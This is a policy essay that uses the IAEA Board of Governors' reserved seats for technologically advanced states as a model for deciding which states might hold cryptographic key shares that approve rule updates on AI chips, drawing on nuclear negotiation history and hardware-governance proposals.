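# Reserved seats for technologically advanced states: the IAEA Board of Governors as a model for AI chip producers

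## How the IAEA's designated seats and AI chip keys work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. All its members meet once a year in the General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors does most of the governing. The Agency's founding treaty, the Statute, reserves some of the Board's seats for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" and fills the rest by regional election.

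Proposals to govern artificial intelligence through its hardware raise a similar allocation problem. Some researchers want AI chips to enforce built-in rules on what the chips may compute, and several states to hold the cryptographic keys needed to change those rules. Somebody would have to decide which states get a key. A few states supply steps in chipmaking that others cannot easily replace, and the IAEA's reserved seats are a precedent for guaranteeing such states a key.

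### Who sits on the Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA Statute, the outgoing Board each year designates the ten members most advanced in atomic energy technology, including the production of source materials (uranium and thorium before enrichment). If any of the eight areas of the world listed in the article has none of these ten, the Board also designates that area's most advanced member. Both groups hold what are called designated seats.

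The size of the group therefore depends on how the ten members are spread across the eight areas. The Board would add no members if the ten covered every area, and seven if they were all in one. In practice, the ten leave three areas out, so there are thirteen designated seats.

Which states count among the ten, and which sit for an area, has to be inferred. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, a history of the Board's composition drawn from the Agency's archives, notes that only the memorandum for the first General Conference, in 1957, separated the two groups. It put Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States in the five seats then reserved for the most advanced states, and Australia, Brazil, India, Japan and South Africa in the area seats. The memorandum for 2025–26, IAEA's *Election of Members of the Board of Governors* (2025), names Australia,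 Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in one undivided list. None of these is in the Middle East and South Asia, so the rule requires a thirteenth member from that area. India has held a designated seat on every Board that Mayhew tabulates.

The rule's wording shows which designated members are among the ten and which hold area seats in most cases. The Board adds one area member, and only for an area where none of the ten is located, so if an area has two or more designated members, they must all belong to the ten. That accounts for eight of the ten: Canada and the United States in North America, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in Western Europe, and China and Japan in the Far East. Australia, Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa are each the only designated member in their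 area, and two of them must complete the ten. Russia is almost certainly one. India is probably the other, because its nuclear power programme is much larger than those of Brazil and South Africa, and Australia has no power reactors. If so, Australia, Brazil and South Africa hold the three area seats.

The General Conference elects the other 22 members. Article VI fixes quotas for twenty of them and leaves two seats floating between areas.

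| Area | Designated members, 2025–26 | Elected seats |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Canada, United States | 0 |
| Latin America | Brazil | 5 |
| Western Europe | France, Germany, Netherlands, United Kingdom | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | Russia | 3 |
| Africa | South Africa | 4 |
| Middle East and South Asia | India | 2 |
| South East Asia and the Pacific | Australia | 1 |
| Far East | China, Japan | 1 |
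| Floating | none | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 22 |

One floating seat goes to the Middle East and South Asia, to South East Asia and the Pacific, or to the Far East. The other goes to Africa, to the Middle East and South Asia, or to South East Asia and the Pacific. Angola, elected in September 2026, took one of six African seats, according to allAfrica's *Southern Africa* (2026). The Statute guarantees Africa four elected seats, and South Africa's designated seat makes five, so the sixth is presumably the floating seat open to Africa.

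These numbers come from amendments. The Board originally had 23 members and, until 1973, reserved separate seats for producers of source material and for a supplier of technical assistance. That year's amendment abolished those seats and raised the number of "most advanced" members to nine. The General Conference adopted a change in 1984 that raised the number to ten to make room for China, and it entered into force in 1990. According to a record Mayhew quotes, the Board recommended this change "unanimously and even without any discussion". A further enlargement, adopted in 1999, has not yet entered into force.

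### Terms, votes and powers

Designated members serve for one year, and the Board can name the same states every year. Elected members serve for two years, so the conference fills half the elected seats at each session. IAEA (2024) lists eleven states newly elected that September, and IAEA (2025) lists eleven more. An elected member cannot be re-elected for the following term, but the Board can designate it. Argentina and Italy, elected in 2024, could therefore stay on after September 2026 only if the outgoing Board designated them.

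The timing favours the sitting members. The Board must designate members at least sixty days before the General Conference opens. In 2026 it did so at its June meeting. In EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 8* (2026), the European Union took note of the decision to designate "the countries most advanced in nuclear technology" for 2026–27. The conference met in mid-September and voted only on the elected seats. Every Board member has a vote, so the designated states help choose the next year's designated states. The wider membership cannot confirm or reject the choice.

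Each Board member has one vote and no veto, however it got its seat. Most questions are decided by a simple majority of those present and voting, but setting the amount of the budget takes a two-thirds majority. A quorum is two-thirds of all members, or 24 on a Board of 35.

A designated seat gives a state a regular vote on the Board's decisions, which cover a broad range of matters, some of them highly political. The Board examines the Agency's programme and budget and makes recommendations on them to the General Conference. It approves safeguards agreements, under which the Agency verifies that a state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also approves the publication of safety standards, recommends new states for membership, and considers requests for help with nuclear projects. It appoints the Director General for a four-year term, subject to the conference's approval. Some of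 its decisions concern a single government, such as the resolution it adopted in June 2026 on Iran's safeguards obligations (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

### How an AI chip is made

AI chip production has several steps, and different firms in different countries dominate them, so there is no single industry in which a state could be "most advanced".

Engineers first design the circuits of a processor suited to the calculations that AI systems need. The American company Nvidia leads this market. A fabrication plant then builds the circuits onto silicon wafers. The Taiwanese company TSMC is the main fabricator, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States as the other two firms that dominated advanced logic chips as of 2023. At that time, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could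 make the more advanced chips, which the industry labels as below 14 nanometres.

A fabrication plant depends in turn on lithography machines, which use light to project circuit patterns onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and the machines that produce it come from ASML in the Netherlands. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply data fast enough that it doesn't sit idle. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory. Packaging then mounts the processor and its memory on a common base and connects them. TSMC does much of this work for AI chips, but it can also be done in a country that had no part in the earlier steps.

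O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) observe in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that the leading firms in chip design, fabrication and equipment are mostly in countries allied with the United States. But no one state controls every step. The Netherlands matters because of its lithography machines, Taiwan because of its fabrication plants, and South Korea largely because of its memory chips. A rule that reserved a key for "chip producers" would have to specify which of these contributions qualifies a state to hold one.

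### How a chip checks a signature

The proposed rules would be stored in firmware, the low-level software that runs a device's components. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called flexHEG, in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second, smaller chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out pass through the guarantee processor. Its firmware can enforce rules, such as requiring any model trained with more than a given amount of computation to include particular safety features. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

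Rules for a fast-moving technology need revision, so the firmware must accept updates, but it must reject those from an owner who wants to switch the rules off. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points to public key cryptography, the method that consumer devices already use. The signer keeps a private key secret, and the device stores the mathematically linked public key.

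To sign a firmware file, the signer first computes a hash, a short number that is derived from the whole file and changes if anyone alters it. The signer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. When the device receives the update, it computes the hash itself and uses the public key to check that the signature matches. In a slightly simplified version of the RSA scheme, the public key is a pair of numbers *n* and *e*, and the private key is a number *d*. For a hash *h*, the signer computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*, which is the remainder after dividing *h*^*d* by *n*. The device checks that *s*^*e* mod *n* equals *h*. If *n* is large enough, nobody is known to be able to work out *d* from the public key with ordinary computers, so the device can check signatures without holding anything that would let its owner forge one.

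An owner who dislikes a new ruleset could refuse the signed update and keep running the old one, as *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* acknowledges. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a guarantee processor that goes without an update for, say, three months should stop the chip from operating. Whoever signs updates could then eventually stop chips simply by not signing any more updates.

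### How states could share the power to sign

On an ordinary device, only the manufacturer signs updates. Petrie and colleagues leave open who would sign for an AI chip, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. For a multilateral agreement, they suggest that some key states, or a large majority of participating states, would have to sign each change to the ruleset. The states whose signatures a chip checks are called its approvers.

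The simpler of the two basic ways to divide the power to sign updates is to give each state its own private key. With five states and a signing threshold of three, the chip stores five public keys and accepts an update that carries three valid signatures. Everyone can see which states signed.

The alternative is one joint key in five fragments, any three of which suffice. The usual construction relies on the fact that three points determine a quadratic curve and two do not. A dealer hides the secret key *s* in the curve *f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*², where *a* and *b* are random and all arithmetic is done modulo a large prime. The dealer then gives the first state *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on. Any three states can reconstruct the curve and compute *s* = *f*(0), but two states learn nothing about *s* because every possible value still fits their two points. In modern versions, the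 states compute the signature jointly from their fragments, so the full key never exists in one place.

For the chip, the two arrangements differ mainly in what it has to store. With separate keys, the chip stores a list of named approvers, which must be updated when the membership changes. With a joint key, the chip stores a single public key, and the holders can redistribute key fragments among themselves without changing the hardware, but the finished signature does not show who took part. In either arrangement, a key share is one participant's part in the power to sign. A reserved share would be set aside for a chip producer, as a designated seat is set aside for an advanced nuclear state.

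### What exists in 2026

Chips that check for a single party's signature are already on the market. Ansari, who rated the feasibility of twenty hardware mechanisms in April 2026, describes how Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, checks signed firmware at startup using keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. The check protects Nvidia's firmware from interference but gives no government a say.

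Shared control is much further off. Ansari sorts proposals into four categories and places schemes that require several parties to sign before a large training run can start in the lowest, "speculative", reporting that no prototype exists. Approving a training run is different from approving a new ruleset, but both depend on chips that can require several parties' signatures. The enclosed guarantee processor is one category higher because it still needs research and development. For on-chip metering of computation, which many proposals also include, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development, then four more years before enough chips carry it. The list of states that dominate chipmaking may have changed by then. Ansari warns that such schemes depend on the present concentration of manufacturing, which may not last much longer than the development work.

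*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that adoption limits this kind of governance more than technical feasibility does, and that the most immediate objection is that leading AI nations might not accept verification in their chips at all. It responds partly on commercial grounds, arguing that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several national ones and might gain access to more markets. These benefits give firms a reason to go along, but they are a weaker reason for a government to let foreign states help decide what its chips may do.

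The technical literature mostly doesn't address this political choice. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, separates an agreement's rules, institutions and technical mechanisms, and examines only the mechanisms. Ansari lists the selection of signatories as an open question. The same paper notes an existing proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, but no published plan appears to apply Article VI's rule on advanced states to chip keys. Applying lessons from the Board to chip keys therefore means extrapolating from nuclear experience.

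Petrie and colleagues concede that a state that can make chips could gradually leave even a strictly enforced agreement by producing new ones without the guarantee processor. A state that only buys chips cannot leave this way. The case for reserving some key shares for chip producers starts from this difference, which might or might not be enough to justify it. The alternatives are to give every participating state an equal claim to a share, or to give all the shares to a small group chosen on other grounds.

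## The case for reserving a say for chip producers

The founders of the IAEA also had to deal with a few states that needed an agreement less than the others did. In the mid-1950s a handful of countries had the uranium and technology that the new Agency would distribute, and they wrote the first drafts of its Statute. There are three arguments for giving such states reserved seats: they can withhold supply, they have the expertise, and they will not join without protection against being outvoted. Each argument can be applied to chip producers, with different results.

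### The bargain of 1955–56

Uranium producers had a place in the IAEA negotiations almost from the start. In the summer of 1954, when the Soviet Union was still holding back, the United States turned to Britain and Canada. They then added France and the two chief uranium producers, South Africa and Belgium, whose ore came from its colony in the Congo. Australia and Portugal followed, so that the group would include every substantial producer outside the Soviet bloc, according to the US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956).

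These eight states argued about the Board more than about anything else. They expected the Agency to depend for years on materials from a few suppliers, and they thought it unrealistic to ignore this. They considered weighting votes by the size of each state's contribution, but experts advised that contributions were too hard to value. They also considered naming Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States as permanent members. According to the US State Department, they decided against this because other states would probably develop important nuclear programmes and because a permanent member might fail to contribute much. Another obstacle was that all eight also wanted permanent seats for themselves.

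The draft circulated in August 1955 proposed a Board of 16. Five seats would go to the main contributors of technical assistance and fissile material (the enriched uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction). Another five would go to other principal producers of source material, and the General Conference would elect the remaining six. Fischer, who took part in the talks and later wrote a history of the Agency, explains that eight producers would have shared the second group of five seats. The draft had to name them, partly because some uranium production figures were still secret.

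Brazil, Czechoslovakia, India and the Soviet Union joined the group for a working-level meeting that opened in Washington in February 1956. Early in the meeting, India proposed the eight-area formula on which the Board is still based. At one point the twelve countries had settled everything except the Board, and they postponed further meetings for a few weeks, hoping to resolve that issue, according to minutes of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The group adopted its text on 18 April.

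| Ground for the seat | Eight-nation draft, 1955 | Twelve-nation draft, 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading atomic powers | 5 | 5 |
| Most advanced state in each remaining area | 0 | 5 |
| Other producers of source material | 5 | 2 |
| Supplier of technical assistance | 0 | 1 |
| Election by the General Conference | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 16 | 23 |

Reserved seats were still a majority, 13 of 23, but most of them now went to technologically advanced states. By Fischer's count, nine of the twelve negotiating states could expect to sit on the Board continuously, and the other three would serve every second year. All twelve therefore gained from the rule they helped write, which suggests that bargaining power shaped the result at least as much as principle did.

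The twelve also removed a condition in the eight-nation draft, which, as Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) point out in *Atoms for Peace*, had required states in the reserved seats to make actual contributions to the Agency. Denmark and Iran tried to restore a version of this requirement at the conference that approved the Statute in autumn 1956. South Africa objected that nobody could easily decide what counted as a contribution or what it was worth. The sponsors withdrew their amendment, so a state could hold a seat as a producer without supplying anything.

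### How the producers made their case

Belgium put the supply argument most bluntly. In March 1956 it described the producers of source material as states "without whom there would be no Agency", as Mayhew records. It claimed representation for them "as a right accruing to them as producers".

The argument from expertise was stated more clearly in 1969, when the members were reviewing the Board's composition. Italy's account of the thinking behind the original Statute, which India welcomed, was that the founders had to combine geographical representation with "the need to call upon the most advanced States to participate directly and continuously". India was defending its own position, since it had held a designated seat since the first Board, and in 1956 its delegate had warned against domination by industrialised states. The point about continuity still has some force, because an elected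 member leaves after two years, while a member that the Board designates every year can build up experience.

The negotiating states made a more modest argument when they defended the whole package at the 1956 conference. Bechhoefer and Stein report that all of them asked the other delegations to leave the formula alone, arguing that political realities allowed no better one. The American delegate called it a finely balanced compromise in which "even one small part cannot be changed without affecting the whole". This is a reason to keep a bargain that states have already struck, but it would support a different bargain equally well. The article passed by 71 votes to 1, with three abstentions.

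### What became of the uranium producers' seats

The seats for source material are the best test of the supply argument, because they were based almost entirely on supply. The Statute named four "other producers" (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal) and gave them two seats to share. No state could hold one of these seats two years in a row, so Belgium alternated with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland. Czechoslovakia and Portugal sat on the first Board in 1957 and again in 1963.

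The arrangement looked temporary even in 1956. Critics had been promised that the General Conference would consider a review of the Statute at its fifth session. Bechhoefer and Stein explain that such a review would reconsider the source-material seats in particular, because many more states were likely to become large producers of uranium or thorium within five years.

The Agency also needed the producers less than its founders had expected. It never became a bank for nuclear materials, or much of a clearing house for them. According to Fischer, one of the chief reasons was that many members of the US Congress preferred to supply partner countries directly, so that Congress could choose who received American material. Because the Agency distributed so little, a producer that withheld its uranium would have had little effect on it.

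By 1969 Belgium itself had changed its argument and proposed allocating seats by installed nuclear power capacity, work on the fuel cycle and broader contributions to nuclear technology. Five rival amendments reached the General Conference in 1970, and according to Mayhew's summary, none kept a separate category for producers of source material. The conference voted 54 to 9, with 13 abstentions, to adopt the amendment that raised the number of "most advanced" members from five to nine.

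The amendment took effect in June 1973 and ended the source-material seats, which had existed for less than sixteen years. Czechoslovakia won an elected seat that September, while Belgium, Poland and Portugal had no seat, but all four countries stayed in the Agency.

Producing uranium still helped a state qualify for a seat, because the test of who is "most advanced" includes the production of source materials, but it was no longer enough by itself. In 1977 five states proposed five more elected seats for Africa and for the Middle East and South Asia. Niger argued that it would be "absurd" if regions with the principal uranium producers could not make themselves heard on the Board. The General Conference asked only for further consideration, and a smaller version of the proposal failed to win consensus the next year.

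### Which chip suppliers resemble the uranium producers

Supply gives chip producers more initial leverage than it gave Belgium. The IAEA could operate without much uranium of its own, but a ruleset can't bind new chips unless their makers install the hardware that enforces it. States already use their control over supply. The United States heavily controls and monitors chip exports, as Aarne and Petrie (2025) note in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a companion to the flexHEG design study.

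How long such leverage lasts depends on how quickly others can replace what a supplier provides. Uranium producers were vulnerable to losing it because other countries could find and mine their own deposits. No published work seems to rank chip suppliers by how quickly they could be replaced, but the nuclear record suggests a rough order.

Advanced packaging is probably the closest parallel to uranium, since a country can do it without making the chips or the memory. High-bandwidth memory is a less clear case because it has three main makers, so a customer that lost one could turn to another, although perhaps not for the same quantity. South Korea's claim to a reserved share would be stronger if it rested on Samsung's fabrication of logic chips as well as on memory.

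The United States and Taiwan look more like the reactor states of 1956, because chip design and advanced fabrication depend on experience that a newcomer cannot acquire by securing one scarce input. The Netherlands is harder to classify. Like Belgium in 1956, it supplies something other states need to make the final product. But countries cannot find another source of extreme ultraviolet machines by prospecting, so the Dutch position is much stronger than Belgium's was as long as ASML has no rival. If a rival emerged, the Netherlands could lose that advantage, and it would then have a poor claim to a permanent share based on lithography.

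### Whether expertise requires a key

Technical knowledge lasted longer than uranium as a ground for a seat on the Board. The number of seats for the "most advanced" states has risen from five in 1957 to ten. The original Statute reserved another seat for a supplier of technical assistance, which the negotiators expected to rotate among Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. That seat was also based on skill, but the 1973 amendment abolished it along with the source-material seats.

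The people approving a new ruleset would need expert advice on whether the firmware works as intended, whether an owner could get around it, and which computations it would forbid. Chip designers can help with the first two questions. The third is mainly for people who build and test AI systems, and Aarne and Petrie warn that rules would have to cover technology that even its developers do not yet fully understand. Making lithography machines or memory gives a country no special insight into which training runs are dangerous.

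Firms also hold much of the relevant knowledge. Engineers from Nvidia or TSMC could advise the approvers without their governments holding a key. On some matters the approvers would want experts from elsewhere. Aarne and Petrie propose that every guarantee processor be tested by someone other than its manufacturer, ideally an international body, several member states or both. Expertise is therefore a good reason to give producers a place on a technical committee, but a weaker reason to give them part of the power to sign.

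### Who could leave, and why they might

The IAEA Statute allows a member to withdraw if it is unwilling to accept an amendment. Bechhoefer and Stein saw that this right would be more useful to some states than to others. A country with an Agency-assisted reactor would probably have obligations lasting as long as the project, whereas a supplier of fissile material could write an exit clause into its contract.

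A ruleset for AI chips would sharpen the difference. Aarne and Petrie stress that no participant could abandon such an agreement overnight, because none could rewrite the rules alone. A state could still leave by making unprotected chips, but only gradually as it built up a stock of them, because the chips already in its data centres would keep enforcing the old rules. That would give the other participants time to react.

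Few states, if any, could leave an agreement and still make the most advanced chips alone. Aarne and Petrie observe that no state has a complete domestic supply chain for these chips, and they suggest that states could deliberately keep the chain divided. Taiwan would still need Dutch machines to expand production, and the Netherlands could not produce chips with its lithography machines alone. A group of allied suppliers might leave together. That would be a reason to give the group a say, but it does not show that each member needs its own.

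A country that could make weaker chips entirely at home might be able to leave without anyone's help. A rule that copied the phrase "most advanced" could pass over this less advanced country and reserve a seat for one that dominates one step of chip production but cannot leave.

Suppliers of a single step can also stop others from leaving. If the Netherlands refused to sell machines to a state making unprotected chips, that state would struggle to build more capacity. The other participants would then have a strong interest in Dutch membership, even though the Netherlands poses no threat of making such chips itself.

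A bloc that can leave an agreement may still prefer to stay. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of a race between two blocs, each bloc values winning at 1.5 times the present balance of power, and the first to break the agreement has a 75% chance of winning. They calculate that a perceived risk of catastrophe of about 10% could be enough to keep both blocs in. A simplified calculation gives a similar figure. If the present balance is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are worth 0, breaking the agreement is worth 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 before accounting for the risk of catastrophe. A risk above about 11% brings that value below 1, which makes staying the better choice.

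The model assumes that states which comply with the agreement also keep their present position, but a state without enough power to block new rules might doubt that. Aarne and Petrie describe how other states could combine against it, either by passing a rule that slows down the type of chip or AI model it mainly uses, or by threatening such a rule to make a leading developer share its technology. They therefore expect major states to insist on becoming approvers.

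This protection argument is the most convincing of the three for chips, but it doesn't apply only to producers. A country that makes no chips but runs much of its economy on AI has as much to fear from hostile rules. International organisations have sometimes reserved seats for both sides of a market. Bechhoefer and Stein compare the IAEA Board with the planned council of the Intergovernmental Maritime Consultative Organization, which was to have six seats for the states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, six for those with the largest interest in seaborne trade, and four for elected members.

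States could also get some protection without holding a key. A chip could fall back on a permanent baseline ruleset when its current rules expire, so that no later decision could stop it from running small computations. Aarne and Petrie liken this to a bill of rights and think it would make states more willing to accept rules they cannot veto. But they think a baseline would be very difficult to build into early versions, and they doubt that major states would accept indefinite exclusion from advanced AI research. A baseline might satisfy a state that mainly wants to keep existing services running, but it would do much less for one whose firms are trying to build the next generation of models.

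### Whether the power to leave justifies a share

A state that can leave an agreement will probably get better terms than one that cannot. This explains why the IAEA's negotiators gave their own states seats on the Board, and it may well predict who would get keys to AI chips. But it does not show that the other states ought to agree.

Countries that make no chips might have their own reason to accept unequal rules. If an agreement without the main producers would leave large numbers of chips unprotected, these countries could be safer under unequal rules than under none. This reason holds only if a producer could really leave, a reserved say is what would persuade it to stay, and no smaller concession would work as well. Belgium's claim to a seat as of right did not depend on these conditions, and when the right ended, Belgium and the other three producers stayed in the Agency.

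Giving states a share because they can make unprotected chips would also give other states a reason to acquire that ability. New fabrication plants in more countries would make the agreement harder to enforce, since it relies on there being few places to inspect.

Producers are also better placed than other states to cheat while remaining members. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If somebody slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, this testing would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of catching at least one. They also propose other checks, including cameras and resident inspectors in the factories, because they regard compromised manufacturing as a serious threat.

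A key share could make successful cheating more valuable. Aarne and Petrie describe a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on a large number of chips, then withholds its signature from any change that would close the gap, leaving every other state bound by rules it can evade. They think even the possibility of this could make a ruleset unacceptable to some important states. The danger exists with any approver that can block changes, but it is greatest with one that also makes the hardware.

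The condition that the IAEA's negotiators dropped in 1956 could reduce some of these problems. A producer might keep its reserved share only as long as every AI chip made on its territory, or with its machines, contained a working guarantee processor. South Africa's objection to the Danish and Iranian amendment would carry less weight here, because inspectors would only have to check whether the chips complied, which they would need to do in any case, and would not have to value different kinds of contribution. The share would then depend on what a state continued to supply, and the ability to leave would not be enough to keep it. However, the condition would have an effect only if the other approvers could cancel a share without its holder's signature.

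## The case for equal standing among states

Even a producer that met every condition attached to its share would help make rules for chips in other countries, while most of those countries would have no say over the chips in its data centres. Critics of such arrangements object that a lead in technology gives a state no authority over others. This objection has a legal basis within the IAEA, because Article IV of the Statute commits the Agency to the sovereign equality of its members.

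Since the Board has only 35 seats, equality can mean that states take turns on terms that apply to all of them, which is roughly what regional elections offer. A state that the Board keeps designating does not have to wait for a turn.

### Objections to the founders' draft

Several governments objected to reserved seats before the Agency existed. Commenting on the 1955 draft, Burma warned that seats for the main producers of nuclear material could give a few countries a "monopoly" on the Board, as Mayhew records. Denmark feared "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status". Egypt argued that any country claiming a seat because of its superiority in atomic energy should have to prove that superiority.

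India made this case most strongly at the twelve-nation meeting in March 1956. Its delegate predicted that a few industrialised countries would dominate the Board and create "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it. India nevertheless accepted the final draft, which gave it a designated seat.

At the conference on the Statute that autumn, the Philippines proposed filling the two source-material seats and the technical-assistance seat by election. Elected members would then have held 13 of the 23 seats instead of 10. But the Philippines did not press for a vote, because it wanted to support any project that might lead to an agency.

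### The unwritten promise to Africa and the Middle East

The original Statute treated Africa and the Middle East as one area. Ghana's delegate later explained that Africa "had been all but non-existent for the rest of the world" until about 1957. The area had one guaranteed elected seat and one designated seat, which went to South Africa, then under apartheid. Three more elected seats were not reserved for any area.

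Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to write a second elected seat for Africa and the Middle East into the Statute. Mexico replied that Latin America would then want a similar guarantee. The amendment failed, and South Africa later said the vote had been tied. South Africa also described an unwritten understanding among the twelve negotiating states that one floating seat would go to Africa and the Middle East and two to Latin America. Some governments did not consider themselves bound by it.

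The understanding broke down for Africa and the Middle East at the first election, in 1957. Egypt won the area's guaranteed seat, but Morocco lost its bid for a floating one. Guatemala and Peru took two of the floating seats, as the understanding provided, and Turkey took the third. In the IAEA's *Official Record of the Fifty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1961), Tunisia's delegate complained that this third seat had since passed to Spain and then West Germany, and that Greece was about to get it. African and Middle Eastern states had no written rule to invoke.

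In 1960 the General Conference asked the Board to propose a remedy. South Africa suggested two more elected seats and Argentina two more designated ones. The Soviet Union wanted to divide the whole Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral states. By Bulgaria's count, the 23 members then included three socialist states, three neutral states from Asia and Africa, and 17 states tied to the West. The Board eventually recommended adding two elected seats and setting written quotas of three seats for Latin America and three for Africa and the Middle East.

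When the conference debated this plan in October 1961, Ethiopia's delegate objected that some countries held reserved seats on the Board through "an historical accident", merely because they held, or had once held, African colonies that produced raw materials. The description fits Belgium, whose claim as a uranium producer had rested on ore from the Congo. Ghana warned that new states might not apply to join the Agency if they thought one group controlled it.

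Czechoslovakia asked the conference to delete a preamble clause protecting each area's existing representation. It argued that the clause would legalise Western Europe's hold on the floating seat. Ethiopia, Ghana, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia all voted for the deletion, but the proposal lost 31 to 20, with seven abstentions. The conference then adopted the Board's plan unanimously.

The same conference elected no African state to the Board, even though there was an African candidate. India called this "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". As a stopgap, the United Kingdom proposed inviting two African states to take part in the Board's work without a vote, an arrangement some Board members called "second-class membership". Ghana and Tunisia took up these places in September 1962, after another election in which no African state won a seat.

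The amendment entered into force in February 1963. Its written quota secured three elected seats for the area, which the understanding had not done, and Congo, Iran and Morocco held them after that year's election.

### The arithmetic of representation

The 1973 amendment made Africa a separate area, joined the Middle East to South Asia and raised the number of elected seats to 22. In 1977, Bangladesh, Egypt, Libya, Nigeria and Pakistan asked for three more elected seats for Africa and two more for the Middle East and South Asia.

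The sponsors based their case on proportions. Africa had 25 of the Agency's 109 members (23%) but only 15% of the Board's seats. The Middle East and South Asia had 16 members (15%) but only 10% of the seats. Pakistan added that states in these two areas waited more than nine years on average for a turn on the Board, compared with less than six elsewhere. The proposal would have given Africa at least 8 of 39 seats (21%) and the Middle East and South Asia at least 5 (13%), so the two areas would have reached full proportionality only if they also won floating seats.

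The United States replied that technological advancement and financial support for the Agency should count alongside geography. Bangladesh retorted that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution". The United Kingdom doubted that a larger Board could work efficiently.

In 1983 Egypt illustrated the grievance by noting that 23 of 60 members had been on the Board in 1957, 25 of 75 in 1963 and 34 of 103 in 1973. In 2025, Mayhew reports, two-thirds of the membership was 120 states, which implies a total of 179 or 180.

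| Year | IAEA members | Board seats | Share of members on the Board | Elected seats per 100 members without a reserved seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 60 | 23 | 38% | 21 |
| 1963 | 75 | 25 | 33% | 19 |
| 1973 | 103 | 34 | 33% | 24 |
| 2025 | about 180 | 35 | 19% | 13 |

The last column complicates Egypt's account, because the 1973 amendment improved the odds for states without a reserved seat, and those odds fell sharply only afterwards, as the Agency grew and the number of elected seats stayed at 22. If those states took equal turns, each would now begin a two-year term about every 15 years, compared with about every eight years in 1973. In practice some wait longer, and the twelve members that belong to no area group cannot stand for election.

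None of the next decade's proposals succeeded, not even the reduced plan of 1978, which asked for only one seat for each of the two areas. Nigeria suggested redistributing the existing seats. Spain proposed a formula under which the Board would grow with the Agency's membership, and in 1985 settled on a figure of 44 seats. Belgium supported Spain's plan partly because it preserved the "blocking third", the votes needed to stop a decision that requires a two-thirds majority. Belgium said no proposal could succeed without a blocking third.

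In a 1987 paper, the United States argued that a Board of 44 members would find it harder to reach consensus and might turn from an executive body into a legislative one. These were reasonable concerns about adding nine seats, but they do not explain why the members could not agree to add two in 1978, given that the Board backed an additional designated seat for China in 1984 without discussion.

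In 1988 a working group tested six formulas for dividing the seats and recommended none. Its only concrete result was that two of the Board's committees, on technical assistance and on the budget, opened their meetings to states outside the Board. The Philippines was still objecting, as it had in 1956, that an organisation open to all states could not justify different classes of member.

### Iran and the "quasi-permanent" members

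Iran has led the more recent criticism. In 2012 its delegate appealed to sovereign equality, saying that all members should take part directly in decisions affecting their sovereign rights (IAEA, *Record of the Tenth Meeting*, 2012). The following year Iran called for a larger Board and a revision of its permanent seats (Rajabova, *Iran offers restructuring of IAEA*, 2013). In 2015 its delegate attacked the "self-perpetuating, quasi-permanent membership" of technologically advanced states (IAEA, *Record of the Fifth Meeting*, 2015).

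Iran had an interest in weakening the Board, which was scrutinising its nuclear programme. One Iranian proposal would have moved much of the Board's authority to the General Conference, where Iran's allies had more influence, according to The National's *Under renewed IAEA pressure, Iran seeks to blunt UN nuke agency's powers*. In 2012 the United States dismissed Iran's agenda item as an attempt to politicise the conference.

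Whatever Iran's motive, the outgoing Board does choose the designated members, and states such as Canada, France and Japan have held these seats on every Board that Mayhew tabulates. France answered in 2015 that the existing practices were imperfect but did not need an immediate overhaul, and that states outside the Board could already make statements at its meetings. Germany wanted members to ratify the enlargement adopted in 1999 before considering anything else. In their replies, neither country gave a reason why advanced states should keep their seats without election.

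### States that use AI chips but make none

AI computing power is concentrated in even fewer countries than nuclear technology was in the 1950s. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters, China has about 15%, and all other countries share the remaining tenth.

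The same paper cites a 2024 count of public cloud regions, the sites where companies rent out computing power. Only 30 countries had sites offering graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. China and the United States together had 49 of these sites, and the rest of the world had 52. The count leaves out private and government clusters, so it understates how many countries have some AI chips, but most countries probably have very few.

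A country that hosts chips but makes none has a strong claim to a say in the ruleset. The rules would bind its data centres, and it could not escape them by building unprotected chips. It would therefore have less protection against a bad rule than a producer would, and reserved shares would also give it less influence over that rule.

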